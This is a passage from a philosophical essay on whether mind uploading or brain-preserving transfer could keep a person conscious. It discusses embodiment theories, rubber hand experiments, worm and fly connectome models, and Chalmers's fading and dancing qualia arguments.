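where a is a negative number called the spectral exponent. The more the slow waves dominate, the more negative a becomes. It is more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness.

After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, it was in the range of deep sleep, while the exponent in the healthy half of the patients' brains stayed in the range of wakefulness. So the isolated cortex appeared to stay deeply asleep for months or years, even when the children were awake.

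Colombo and colleagues take this as provisional evidence that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. Their caution is reasonable because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and some patients with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small region that was more awake than its surroundings. Activity in the diseased half already somewhat resembled drowsiness before the operation.

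The result probably does not count against premise 2. The isolated cortex appears to be asleep, but the surgeons had cut it off from other parts of the brain as well as from the body. The healthy half also lost its connections to the opposite hemisphere, yet it stayed awake. The important difference seems to be that it kept its links with the thalamus and brainstem, deep structures that help to keep the cortex awake. A brain-preserving transfer would keep these structures, so the slow waves do not show that it would fail. However, living cortex with a good blood supply cannot be relied on to stay awake by itself.

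### Would the vat be a body?

In his story, Dennett says very little about the equipment that keeps his brain alive in Houston. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) ask what such equipment would have to do and argue that anything able to do it would be a body.

The vat would first need to supply blood or something like it. When neurons in one part of a brain become more active, the vessels there deliver more blood, and the brain cannot work properly without this adjustment. The vat would have to make the same adjustment throughout the brain, moment by moment, while replacing oxygen, glucose, salts and proteins and removing waste.

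The brain is also active without outside stimulation, and its needs at any moment depend on that activity. Thompson and Cosmelli infer that no outside operator could control the supply by deciding what the brain should need. The brain and the apparatus would have to regulate each other, much as a brain and body do.

To have ordinary perceptions as well, the brain needs input that fits its own movements. When it commands the eyes to turn, the signals in the optic nerves must immediately change in the right way. A computer could not store the right signals for every possible movement in advance, because the possibilities multiply too quickly. According to Thompson and Cosmelli, the best and probably only solution is to give the brain real sensors and limbs that it can control.

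By now the vat keeps itself going and lets the brain act on the world, so it counts as a body for Thompson and Cosmelli, who do not require a body to be made of flesh. They conclude that philosophers who imagine a conscious brain without a body have imagined a brain with a substitute body. They propose that consciousness belongs to the whole organism, through its regulation of its own life, and that the brain is only part of what consciousness requires.

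The argument is stronger for the blood supply than for the sensors and limbs. The pump in Dallas had to regulate pressure and oxygen continuously to keep the pigs' brains working. But a locked-in patient is conscious even though she controls very little of her body, and so is someone having a vivid dream. Thompson and Cosmelli could accept this, since they use sensors and limbs to explain perceptions like ours, not why a creature is conscious at all. A vat with good circulation and chemistry but no cameras might hold a conscious brain with a very strange inner life, like Dennett's narrator after his last radio link failed.

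### Causes and constituents

The philosopher Ned Block weakens the argument by distinguishing things that cause an experience or make it possible from things that are part of it. If your heart stops, you lose consciousness within seconds, so your experience depends on your heart, but few people would infer that the heart is part of the experience. Block thinks the same applies to the whole body. In his view, it affects what you experience by affecting your brain, and you would have the same experience if something else produced the same brain state. If he is right, Thompson and Cosmelli have shown at most that a brain needs elaborate support.

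The philosopher Jesse Prinz adds that scientists have found cells in the brain whose activity changes along with experience, but none outside it that do so in the same way. When brain areas that represent part of the body are damaged, experience of that part disappears, whereas people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that this research compares one experience with another in people who are already awake. It may explain why someone sees red rather than green, but not why she is conscious at all, which is where they think the body is most likely to matter. The hemispherotomy results support them up to a point, because cortex seems to need something else to keep it awake. But the children's isolated cortex had mainly lost its connection to deeper parts of the brain, and Block can accept that those parts belong to the basis of consciousness.

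Thompson and Cosmelli also compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one. Even if the stomach went through all the same internal states, it would not be digesting anything. This is true, but we can tell that digestion is missing because digestion requires food. The comparison doesn't settle whether experience also requires something outside the brain, which is the question in dispute.

It is hard to see how an experiment could settle it either. Let B be the state of the brain, K the state of the rest of the body and E the experience. Block's view implies that

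P(E | B, K) = P(E | B),

which means that once we know the state of the brain, knowing the state of the body tells us nothing more about the experience. To test this, someone would have to change K while keeping B exactly the same. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that nobody can do this, because brain and body constantly alter each other. They conclude that scientists should explain consciousness in terms of both. But if nobody can separate the two, nobody can show that the body makes a contribution of its own, either. Thompson and Cosmelli even grant that the state of the brain might fix the experience. Their claim is that a good explanation would still have to mention the body.

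This dispute makes little practical difference to a brain-preserving transfer, because the engineers would have to provide circulation, chemical regulation and working connections whether these support consciousness or are part of it. It could matter a great deal for a software transfer. If the body only supports the brain, a program would not need blood, though it may need to model how blood affects neurons. But if the regulation of a living body is part of what consciousness is, a program that copied only the brain would leave out something essential.

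The evidence does not establish premise 2 as it stands, because in every case something still did the body's regulating work. The patients with spinal injuries and locked-in syndrome had their own hearts, lungs and hormones. Pumps supplied the pigs' brains, and neither experiment showed any sign that the animal was conscious. The children's isolated cortex still received blood from a living body, yet it seemed to sleep. The evidence better supports a more modest premise, that a person can probably lose any part of the body outside the brain and remain conscious as long as something else does whatever that part did to keep the brain working. That may be enough for someone who plans to keep her brain, because the robot could carry the pumps.

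## Whether a robot gives an upload a body

An upload would need a computer, electricity and, if it is to act in the world, a robot. It would not need pumps, because a program doesn't use blood. A robot that walks across a room has a body in the everyday sense, since it takes up space and can fall over. But Lawrence and McKeown could agree on every physical fact about such a robot and still disagree about whether a mind running on it had a body, because they set different standards for what counts as having one. Whether moving the software is enough to give an upload a body depends on how demanding our standard is.

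### Grades of embodiment

In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke (2003) distinguishes five notions of the kind of body a thinking system needs. They also appear in his earlier paper *Are Robots Embodied?*. He adds a sixth, about the role of posture and facial expression in social life, but it cuts across the other five.

The least demanding notion of embodiment is *structural coupling*. On one definition that Ziemke quotes, a system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can disturb the other. Software agents can meet this definition, and so does a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind.

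*Historical embodiment* also depends on a system's past. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, counts a system as embodied if it became competent in the environment where it developed. Living things meet this standard, and Riegler thinks a program could too if it organised itself instead of following a designer's plan.

*Physical embodiment* requires a physical body, so it excludes pure software but includes chairs and tables. Some roboticists therefore say that the body must also have sensors and motors. Ziemke considered making this a separate grade but decided against it, because it is hard to distinguish sensors from other channels through which the world affects an object.

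*Organismoid embodiment* requires a body that resembles a living one in its form or its senses. The resemblance can be slight, as in one of Ziemke's examples, a small wheeled robot whose builders set two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears so that it needed less processing to respond to particular sounds. Some researchers think that certain thoughts require a body of the right shape. If people understand "grasping an idea" through grasping objects, a robot without hands could hardly understand the phrase. An upload would be better able to understand it than that robot, because the person it came from had hands when they learned it.

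*Organismic embodiment* requires a living body. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as *autopoietic*, meaning that they continually produce their own parts and so maintain their organisation. Unlike a car, whose parts come from a factory, a cell makes its own membrane. According to Ziemke, only organisms have this kind of embodiment so far, but future machines made of self-repairing materials might achieve it.

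Chrisley and Ziemke's encyclopedia chapter *Embodiment* describes a scale of four grades: physical realisation, physical embodiment, organismoid embodiment and organismal embodiment. Only physical realisation is new. It is McKeown's minimal condition that a mind must run on something physical, which any running program meets.

The table applies both scales to a living brain in a robot, an upload in a robot, and an upload whose body and surroundings are simulated.

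| Grade | Living brain in a robot | Upload in a robot | Upload in a simulated body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Structural coupling | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly to a simulated world |
| Historical embodiment | Yes, but mostly with another body | Disputed, since the history is the original person's | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Physical embodiment | Yes | Yes | No, unless the computer counts |
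| Organismoid embodiment | If the robot resembles a living body | If the robot resembles a living body | If a simulated resemblance counts |
| Organismic embodiment | In part, since the brain is alive but the robot is not | Not with any present robot | No |

Running the program is enough to give an upload physical realisation and the trivial coupling that even a rock has. Any other form of embodiment it gets comes from the robot. Moving the software is therefore enough for embodiment in several ordinary senses, provided the program controls a suitable robot. If embodiment requires a living body, moving the software isn't enough with any robot that engineers can build today.

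A simulated body is harder to classify. In *Embodiment and Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues (2021) add a grade of *virtual embodiment* for a simulated body that interacts with a simulated environment, and they allow such a body to count as organismoid. They also accept that a machine could have organismic embodiment, but only if it is physical, because in their view a system maintains itself in the relevant sense only against forces that really threaten it. A simulated wound is a threat only while the programmers leave it in place.

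How embodied an upload is also depends on where its computer is. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats embodiment as a matter of degree. An agent's sensors, actuators and rules for choosing actions are part of the world, and the more the state of the world can alter them, the more embodied the agent is. By this measure, a simulated agent that learns from rewards is slightly embodied, and living organisms are at the high end of the scale. Controlling the robot by radio from a computer in a vault would be the safest arrangement for an upload, but the upload would rank rather low on this scale. A blow to the robot's head might smash the cameras, but the program would carry on as before. If the computer were inside the head, a blow or a hot day could disturb the processing itself, much as concussion and fever disturb a person's thinking.

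*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) goes further and argues that nothing running on a digital stored-program computer could be embodied the way a living thing is. In an organism, on this view, symbols and physical processes constantly turn into each other, whereas a program affects the world only through the people who use it or through motors attached to its hardware. This difference is real, and better robotic arms and legs would not remove it. But a defender of uploading can accept the difference and ask why a mind should need such a close connection between symbols and physical processes.

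### Linssen and Lemmens on changing bodies

Linssen and Lemmens (2016) argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that uploading would change a person's embodiment but could never abolish it, although people who look forward to uploading sometimes describe it as an escape from the body. They assume that uploading works and that the upload has experiences like the original person's.

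They separate two jobs that the human body does. It keeps the brain alive and protected, and it provides the senses and muscles the brain uses to deal with the world. After an upload, a computer would do the first job, and a robot or a simulated body would do the second. The computer and the robot could be on different continents. The upload could also switch bodies, because that would only require rerouting signals.

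Linssen and Lemmens use evidence from neuroscience to argue that an upload would still need some body. Many areas of the brain, including frontal areas involved in complex thought, form maps of the body or the visual field. Areas that process raw visual features also take part in mental imagery, and the cerebellum, long known for its role in movement, takes part in language. They also cite the theory that abstract ideas develop from bodily ones. According to this theory, we speak of prices going up because as children we watched water rise in a cup. They conclude that the higher functions cannot exist without the parts of the brain that control a body and sense the world.

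This is persuasive as a claim about the brain. It means an emulation would have to include those parts, but they might not have to be connected to anything. The woman born without forearms had brain areas that planned movements of hands she had never had. Locked-in patients can think and answer questions although their motor cortex controls very little. An upload might likewise get by without a body, at least for a while, though its life would be very odd.

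Another difficulty is that Linssen and Lemmens define an upload's embodiment as the body and surroundings that the person perceives as physically real, even if these don't exist. By this definition, a simulated body would do as well as a robot, but an upload that perceived nothing would have no body, however solid its robot was. They can ignore this possibility because they assume that the upload has experiences. Someone who doubts this can't use their definition to show that an upload would be embodied.

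### Cappuccio on the embodied mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) calls cognition embodied when parts of the body beyond the brain play a significant causal or constitutive role in it. Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, discusses a stronger theory, on which a mind cannot exist without a body because the body is part of what makes up the mind. Cappuccio thinks this theory conflicts with uploading, but not because a program is the wrong kind of thing to be a mind. In his view, the conflict has nothing to do with functionalism or computation, and only secondarily concerns whether a machine could be conscious.

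For him, the conflict is over what makes a mind the particular mind it is. The embodied mind theory implies that this depends on the details of the mind's physical make-up. Uploading presupposes that the same mind can move from one vessel to another, which is possible only if we can tell minds apart purely by their patterns.

Two printed copies of a poem are still one poem. But if engineers load one scan of a woman into two robots, and both uploads are conscious, there seem to be two minds with the same pattern. If so, the pattern alone would not determine which mind each one is.

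If Cappuccio is right about the conflict, a better robot would not resolve it. Engineers could give the robot warm skin, a heartbeat and all the woman's scars. The upload might then be a fully embodied mind, but the theory would still imply that it was a different mind from hers.

However, he leaves open whether the embodied mind theory can refute the idea that minds are patterns. Defenders of the theory also have to explain which physical details matter. A person remains the same person after an amputation or a heart transplant, so a mind cannot depend on every detail of its body. If it depended on most of them, the theory would also count against a transfer that keeps the original brain.

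### Emulating the body along with the brain

A defender of software transfer can accept that the mind depends on the body and propose to copy both. Linssen and Lemmens suggest that the model could extend beyond the brain to the retinas, the spinal cord and even the nerves that run to the muscles. It might also include the heart and glands. If a lorry then narrowly missed the robot, a simulated heart would pound and simulated adrenaline would reach the simulated brain. This might restore the bodily side of fear, which Hohmann's patients said they had lost.

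The proposal has a cost in fidelity. Let b(t) be the state of the brain, k(t) the state of the rest of the body and s(t) whatever reaches the body from outside. Then, roughly,

b(t+1) = f(b(t), k(t))

k(t+1) = h(k(t), b(t), s(t)).

If the engineers get f exactly right for a particular person but use an average human body for h, the brain model is still an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, but it receives the wrong k at every step. Its reactions alter the simulated body, which then sends back more wrong signals. The upload would start with the right brain and gradually acquire the moods and habits of someone with a different body. That may be acceptable, since people also change after an illness or a pregnancy, but the upload would not become who the original person would have become.

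To avoid this, engineers would have to scan the body as well. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of one human brain alone, at a resolution of 10 nanometres, would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The brain is only about 2 per cent of an adult's weight. Much of the body could probably be scanned at a coarser resolution, because the brain responds to how much of a hormone is in the blood and not to which cell released it.

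Nobody knows how coarse the model could be. Zanichelli and colleagues list the importance of hormones, chemical signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells among the field's unsolved questions. They also report that current models mostly leave out *neuromodulation*, the chemical signalling that alters how neurons respond to one another.

If an upload had both a simulated body and a robot, the simulated body would get hungry and tired, while the robot would run low on power and overheat. Engineers would have to decide which states of the robot should cause which bodily feelings, and they could not learn this from a scan of the person. A wholly simulated world would avoid the mismatch, but then the upload would have no physical body. Someone who thinks an upload needs a living body would not accept a simulated metabolism as a substitute in either case.

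### How easily people accept a foreign body

An upload would wake up in a body it had never used. Experiments suggest people can quickly come to feel that a new body part is their own. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published the original rubber hand experiment. Ten people sat with one arm hidden behind a screen and a life-sized rubber hand in front of them, while the experimenters stroked both hands with paintbrushes at the same time. After ten minutes, people tended to report feeling the touch where they saw the brush, and some said the rubber hand felt like their own. In a further test, people closed their eyes and tried to point to the hidden hand, but missed in the direction of the rubber one. The effect was much weaker when the two brushes were out of sync.

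In 2008 Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues reported that they had also produced the illusion in people who had lost a hand, by touching the stump and a rubber hand at the same time. The amputees' skin responded when the researchers threatened the rubber hand. In 2011 Paul Marasco and colleagues described two amputees whose surgeons had redirected the nerves of the missing hand to other skin. Whenever someone touched the prosthesis, a small device pressed on that skin. The amputees' questionnaire answers, their judgements of timing and the temperature of the stump all suggested that they had begun to treat the prosthesis as part of themselves.

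People can also experience a whole artificial body as their own. In 2008 Valeria Petkova and Ehrsson showed people the view from cameras on a mannequin's head, looking down at its body. When the researchers stroked the mannequin's belly and the person's own belly at the same time, people felt as if the mannequin's body were theirs. Linssen and Lemmens describe a similar effect with remote-controlled robots. Someone who sees through the robot's camera and steers it soon feels present where the robot is. If the experimenter holds the robot over a cliff, the operator's skin reacts as if the operator were in danger.

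This flexibility has limits. Linssen and Lemmens report that delays spoil the sense of presence, as does a mismatch between where people see an object and where they feel it. Some bodies may also be too foreign. Humans lack the nerve circuits in the spine and the base of the brain that produce the rhythms a snake uses to slither and a crow uses to fly. A robot with two arms and two legs would be a safer choice than a mechanical crow.

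Everyone in these experiments had a living brain with years of experience of a human body. The results are encouraging for a transfer that preserves the brain, but their relevance to an upload depends on whether it is conscious. If it is, and its program works as the brain did, it would probably get used to a well-designed robot. If it is not, no robot could feel like its own body. In any case, feeling that something is part of your body doesn't make it so. People in Botvinick and Cohen's experiment felt that a rubber hand was their own, but it never became part of their bodies.

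### Worms and flies with artificial bodies

So far, researchers have connected bodies only to models of much smaller nervous systems. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a diagram of their connections in 1986. In 2014 the programmer Timothy Busbice used that diagram to control a wheeled Lego robot. Each simulated neuron added up its inputs, giving more weight to connections with more synapses, and fired when the total passed a threshold. A sonar sensor replaced the worm's sense of touch at the nose. Signals meant for the muscles on the worm's left and right sides drove the left and right wheels. The robot stopped when something came close to its nose and went forward when Busbice stimulated the neurons that detect food.

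The wiring came from real worms, but Busbice chose the threshold, the sonar and how the muscles mapped to wheels. The wiring diagram does not show how strongly each synapse acts in a living worm. Worms also crawl by bending their bodies, so there was no simple way to measure how closely the robot's movement matched theirs. Later models include a simulated body that bends. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some of these models link nerves, body and surroundings in a continuous loop and reproduce basic worm behaviour. But researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, so much of each model remains unchecked.

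Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly in 2024, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. They took the wiring from electron microscope images, along with predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule,

τ dv/dt = g − (v − v₀),

where v is its voltage, v₀ its resting voltage, g the input from other neurons and τ a constant that sets how quickly the voltage changes. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and v resets. The researchers set the strength of a connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant, the same for the whole brain. They tuned this constant so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would produce a reasonable response in a motor neuron used for feeding.

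The team then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. Most of the predictions matched the results of experiments in which light switched particular neurons on or off in living flies. This is good evidence that the wiring contains much of the information needed to explain these two behaviours. But the model has no body, its neurons do not fire until someone stimulates them, and it leaves out the chemical signals that make a hungry fly respond differently to sugar.

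In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that Shiu had joined, released a video of this brain model controlling a simulated body from NeuroMechFly, an existing physical simulation of a fruit fly. The simulated fly walks, cleans its antennae and feeds. The connections in the brain model came from a real fly, but the team selected a small number of the model's neurons to act as commands for walking, turning and grooming. Separate controllers then turned the commands into leg movements. In a living fly, much of this work happens in the nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to our spinal cord and was not part of the brain model.

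Critics objected to calling this fly an "upload", since much of its lifelike movement came from the controllers. The objection is fair, but the brain model may still have contributed. One way to find out how much would be to scramble the model's connections and run the simulation again. If the fly still walked smoothly, the wiring could not be the reason. If it stopped finding food or began cleaning its antennae at random, the wiring must have mattered for those choices.

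Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, regard embodiment mainly as a way to test models. Researchers can compare a model with recordings of brain activity that they did not use to build it. They can also connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. If the behaviour is wrong, the model is missing something or has something wrong. Correct behaviour is weaker evidence that the model is right, because recordings of ordinary brain activity often fit many different settings of the same model. A fly model may therefore behave correctly for the wrong reasons, in which case it is a simulation of the animal and not an emulation.

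Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model did well on all of them, and on some dimensions every model fell short. They add that the field has no agreed standard for evaluating models and that researchers do not yet routinely give them interactive bodies.

None of these projects tested whether a model was conscious. Shiu and colleagues studied how neurons fire and how flies behave, and Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality from their survey. Scientists have not agreed on whether a real fly is conscious.

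## The case that the right software is enough

Nobody could tell whether an upload was conscious just by watching it behave, so the main argument that it would be conscious is a thought experiment. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) considers what would happen to his experience if someone replaced his neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. He concludes that qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red or the throb of a headache, depend on how the parts of a system affect one another and not on what the parts are made of.

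Chalmers argues that experience is an organisational invariant, meaning that any system with the same causal topology, or *functional organisation*, as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience when the two are in corresponding states. The states must correspond because a sleeping woman may have the same organisation as her waking twin but a different experience. The organisation must also be described in enough detail to determine everything the system can do. For a brain, Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably detailed enough.

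### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers imagines himself with a headache at a basketball game, where the crowd is shouting and the players wear bright red and yellow. Someone replaces one of his neurons with a chip that detects the electrical signals and chemicals that arrive, works out how the neuron would have responded, and sends out the right signals and chemicals. Once two neighbouring neurons are chips, they can exchange digital signals directly, so chemical signals are needed only where chips meet living cells. The replacements continue until no neurons remain. Chalmers calls the finished system Robot. It cheers when he would have cheered and complains of the same headache.

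The argument that Robot is conscious runs as follows:

1. A chip can do everything that a neuron does to its neighbours.
2. So someone could replace every neuron in turn without changing the brain's functional organisation.
3. If Robot were not conscious, consciousness would have vanished suddenly or faded gradually along the way.
4. It would not vanish suddenly.
5. It would not fade gradually.
6. So Robot is conscious.

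If consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron could make the difference between experiencing a basketball game vividly and experiencing nothing. Someone could turn the whole experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers knows of no basic law of nature with such a jump. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, and he could repeat the experiment inside the crucial neuron until consciousness depended on a few molecules.

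Small changes do sometimes have large effects. In 2024 Sebastián and Martínez suggested that the vividness of experience, H, might obey an equation such as

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L rises and falls with the number of working neurons. As long as L is at least −1/4, H can settle at about 0.7 or higher. Just below −1/4 the only value at which it can settle is zero, so the loss of one more neuron would end experience altogether. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that they give no reason to think experience obeys such an equation. He adds that even here H passes through every value on its way down. This would be a case of fading, though perhaps a quick one.

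To show what is wrong with fading, Chalmers describes Joe, a system about halfway between himself and Robot. Joe sees tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as the mildest twinge. But Joe's functional organisation is the same as Chalmers's, so he exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If a belief is a state that plays a certain causal role, he also believes what he says. Chalmers finds it very hard to accept that Joe could be conscious, rational and free of any malfunction in his thinking, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. When our own experience fades as we fall asleep, our abilities fade too, and we don't go on believing that we are wide awake.

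The philosopher John Searle imagined that someone in Joe's position might know what was happening. Doctors hold up a red object, and he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees something red. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere in Joe's head for this horror to occur, because his remaining neurons are doing just what they would do in a man enjoying a basketball game. Joe also has no second brain where the horror could occur, unlike the speaker in Dennett's story who cannot control his own voice. That speaker has a complete brain to himself, which has drifted out of step with the other one.

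### Switching between neurons and chips

Even if this argument succeeds, Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. Joe's experience could shift gradually from red to blue without becoming fainter or less varied, and he would still be right about how vivid it was. Chalmers therefore adds a second thought experiment, *dancing qualia*.

Divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Let D be the difference between the experience at the start and the experience at the end, and let d₁ to d₁₀ be the differences made by each stage. If we can measure such differences on a single scale, then

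D ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀,

so at least one stage makes a difference of D/10 or more. Red and blue are so unlike that a tenth of the difference should be noticeable. There must then be two systems that differ in only a tenth of their material but have noticeably different experiences.

Chalmers then imagines both versions of that tenth, the neurons and the chips, in one person's head, with a switch between them. Each flip changes the colour he sees when he looks at the apple on the desk. But his functional organisation is the same in either position, so he doesn't flinch, hesitate or think anything odd has happened, even if the colour changes back and forth while he is paying full attention. Chalmers considers this even less believable than Joe's condition.

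Unlike Dennett's master switch, which changed over the whole brain, this one changes over only a small part. The size matters because switching half the brain might arguably create a new person, and we could not expect that person to remember how the apple used to look.

Chalmers also asks how we know that our own qualia are not dancing now. Molecules in the brain change all the time while its neurons keep doing the same jobs. If changing the material could change experience without changing function, our experience might be changing constantly and nobody would know. We reject that possibility because we assume we would notice, and he thinks we should assume the same about the chips.

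Chalmers acknowledges that the argument has some gaps. It cannot rule out a shift between two similar shades of red, because the shift could happen in ten steps too small to notice, unless colour depends on a brain area small enough to switch all at once. It also cannot rule out a change at the edge of the visual field, where the person isn't paying attention. A computer might also run the brain's processes much faster or slower than neurons do, so its circuits could not be swapped directly with living ones. Chalmers would adjust the system's speed and repeat the test, which leaves only the odd possibility that speed alone changes the colours.

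In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was the stronger one, but according to Mogensen, Chalmers now has more confidence in the fading qualia argument. He has never claimed that either is a proof. He concludes that, as a law of nature, consciousness depends only on causal organisation, and that anyone who denies this has to accept something very implausible.

### Nobody can explain how neurons do it either

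We have no idea how silicon could produce experience, so a conscious robot may seem incredible. Chalmers points out that we have no idea how neurons produce it either. Ned Block imagined the whole population of China organised to do the work of a brain, and thought it absurd that the result would have experiences. Chalmers replies that it seems just as unlikely that a hundred billion neurons would produce experience, even though they do.

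This parity point is a good answer to anyone who rejects conscious chips simply because they seem bizarre. But each of us knows from our own case that at least one brain produces experience, and nobody has comparable evidence about a chip. Chalmers goes further and says we should assume by default that both biological and nonbiological systems can be conscious, since we know of no difference between them that would matter. That assumption is premature because we don't know what makes a brain conscious, so we could easily observe the relevant difference without recognising it.

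### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Premise 1 is easier to accept if neurons only pass electrical pulses to one another. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that neuroscientists have found many other kinds of activity crucial, and that what a thing has to do limits what it can be made of. Swiss cheese, for example, would make a terrible bicycle chain. Mogensen cites her and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith when discussing the hypothesis that only neurons, their supporting cells and the like could have a conscious brain's functional organisation. If so, biology would be indispensable because of what it does, as Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. Block, by contrast, thinks that biology matters even apart from its function.

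A blog post, *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, describes what a chip would need to do everything a neuron does. Its author's confidence in computational functionalism had fallen from about 80 per cent to about 30 per cent. Where and when a chemical signal lands on a neuron may affect how the neuron responds. The chip would therefore need detectors for every such chemical all over its surface, and a computer fast enough to keep up and small enough to fit. It would also have to release chemicals of its own and recycle incoming ones to avoid running out, which would mean carrying out the neuron's reactions instead of simulating them. It may be impossible to reproduce all of a neuron's functions without using a real neuron.

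Most of these difficulties occur where chips meet living cells. An upload with no living cells would not need to make serotonin, only to keep track of what serotonin would have done. So the post gives no strong reason to think that the finished system is impossible. It gives more reason to doubt half-finished systems such as Joe, which the argument needs to get from a conscious brain to a conscious Robot. Chalmers replies that the processing could take place outside the head, and that it would be arbitrary if consciousness survived a change of material only in systems that someone could convert piece by piece. It might be arbitrary, but that objection appeals to simplicity and no longer to anything that happens to Joe.

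Chalmers's principle concerns only systems that have the same organisation, so it would not be refuted if silicon could not duplicate a neuron. But even if true, it would then be of little use to a person planning an upload, because nobody could build a machine it applied to.

A program might reproduce everything that matters in a brain, but only if someone first knows what that is. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which, leaves out too much. In the worm *C. elegans*, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine act on every neuron and synapse. In nervous systems generally, such chemicals can silence a whole circuit or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts. Drugs that act on these chemicals can make a person calm or excited, probably without changing any connections between neurons.

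Mandelbaum concludes that defenders of uploading have two options. They can accept that consciousness depends on our particular biology, which would rule out conscious programs. Or they can become "subneural functionalists" and hold that the organisation needed for consciousness lies below the level of neurons, perhaps in their biochemistry. The second option is compatible with Chalmers's principle, which allows any level of detail. But whole brain emulation was attractive because engineers would not need to record everything. Mandelbaum thinks emulation would be out of reach for a very long time, and perhaps impossible to compute, if they had to copy a brain molecule by molecule.

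A less exact copy may be enough. Alcohol, caffeine and fever affect neurons throughout the brain, and people usually remain conscious. One reader of the blog post argued that an emulation must include whatever plays a systematic role, whether in neurons or in other cells, but could leave out accidents. If a stray connection made someone think of the Red Army once every five years, a few seconds after thinking of bananas, she would still be herself without it. These examples suggest that a mind can tolerate many small changes, but they all involve living neurons. They help show how accurate a copy must be, but they don't show that a chip would be enough.

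### Could someone fail to notice?

Joe's reports never change because the thought experiment does not allow them to. Every chip passes on what its neuron would have passed on, so he says what he would have said. Let R be the fact that his reports stay the same. Then

P(R | experience stays) = P(R | experience fades) = 1,

and R is no evidence for either view. Chalmers imagines having the switch installed in his own head and predicts that he would come out even more convinced that function settles experience. He admits that this would not be proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. But he would come out equally convinced if his colours had been dancing all along, so his conviction would carry no weight.

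He also predicts that people will soon accept friends and relatives with partly replaced brains as conscious, and that doubting their consciousness will come to seem like doubting that of people of another ethnicity. The first prediction is probably right. But people of every ethnicity have the same kind of brain, so the comparison works only if changing the brain's material makes no difference to consciousness.

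The argument therefore depends on a different premise, that a rational, attentive being cannot be so badly wrong about its own experience. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* explains that Chalmers faces what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls an "audience problem" here. The people Chalmers needs to persuade already distrust Robot when it says that it is conscious, so they have no obvious reason to trust Joe, who is half made of chips and says the same things.

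Chalmers can answer that he assumes Joe is conscious, rather than relying on Joe's word. In every case we know of, conscious beings who are thinking clearly can judge their experiences reasonably well. But all of those cases involve living brains. If experience depends on living tissue, replacing that tissue could break the usual link between what a person feels and what they judge. The reliability of ordinary people would then be weak evidence about Joe.

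Some real people are also badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their thinking is impaired, while Joe's works as well as Chalmers's own. Block objects that Joe's introspection is plainly going wrong, since he believes he sees bright red when he sees pink. Joe counts as healthy only if health depends on functional organisation alone, which critics dispute. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers has not adequately justified his assumption about introspection, but says that someone may yet repair it.

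Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, replies similarly to the dancing colours. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals after the switch, it isn't absurd that introspection would miss a real change. A reader pointed out in Chalmers's defence that he never called such a change a contradiction, only something we should not expect in the actual world. But introspection can't detect the change unless it alters a signal somewhere. The dancing seems absurd mainly to people who already believe that whatever we experience must affect how we think.

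Mogensen has a more surprising reply, which accepts that conscious people are good judges of their experience. He suggests that Joe may be a borderline case of consciousness, rather than conscious with dim experiences or definitely unconscious. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replaced the metal with gold, a speck at a time, there would at some stage be no fact about whether it was still a bronze of Aristotle, but it would never become a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, if seeing the basketball game is a certain pattern of brain activity, then as chips replace neurons it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is still *brain* activity, but it never turns into the pattern for seeing pink. Joe then has no dim experience to be wrong about, and we have no experience of how accurate borderline cases are.

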